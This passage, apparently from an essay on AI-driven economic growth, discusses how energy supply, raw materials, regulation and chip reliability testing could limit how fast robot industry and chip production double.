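Limits on raw materials and energy would eventually end such growth. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, or roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If robot industry starts at 1% of present energy use, it can double about 13 times before it needs 1% of all sunlight, the same share that GATE allows for chips. In the example, it would reach that point before its doubling time fell to a week. This limit is too distant to prevent the early doublings, but a lack of mines and power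 lines could slow them. Robots might open mines faster, or extract metal from ore too poor to be worth mining today.

Regulation could slow robots at every stage, since a town that rejects a data center may also reject a robot factory. Forethought replies that governments differ, and that authoritarian ones might have an advantage because they can push projects through. But an authoritarian country would still need the whole supply chain, and China can't make EUV machines or the most advanced chips.

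Testing is harder to speed up. A common reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and testing ten times as many chips at once doesn't shorten the test. AI could use simulations to reject bad designs beforehand, but engineers need real measurements to check a simulation, especially for a new material or machine. A company could also start production before the test ends, as vaccine makers did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and risk having to throw away everything it has made.
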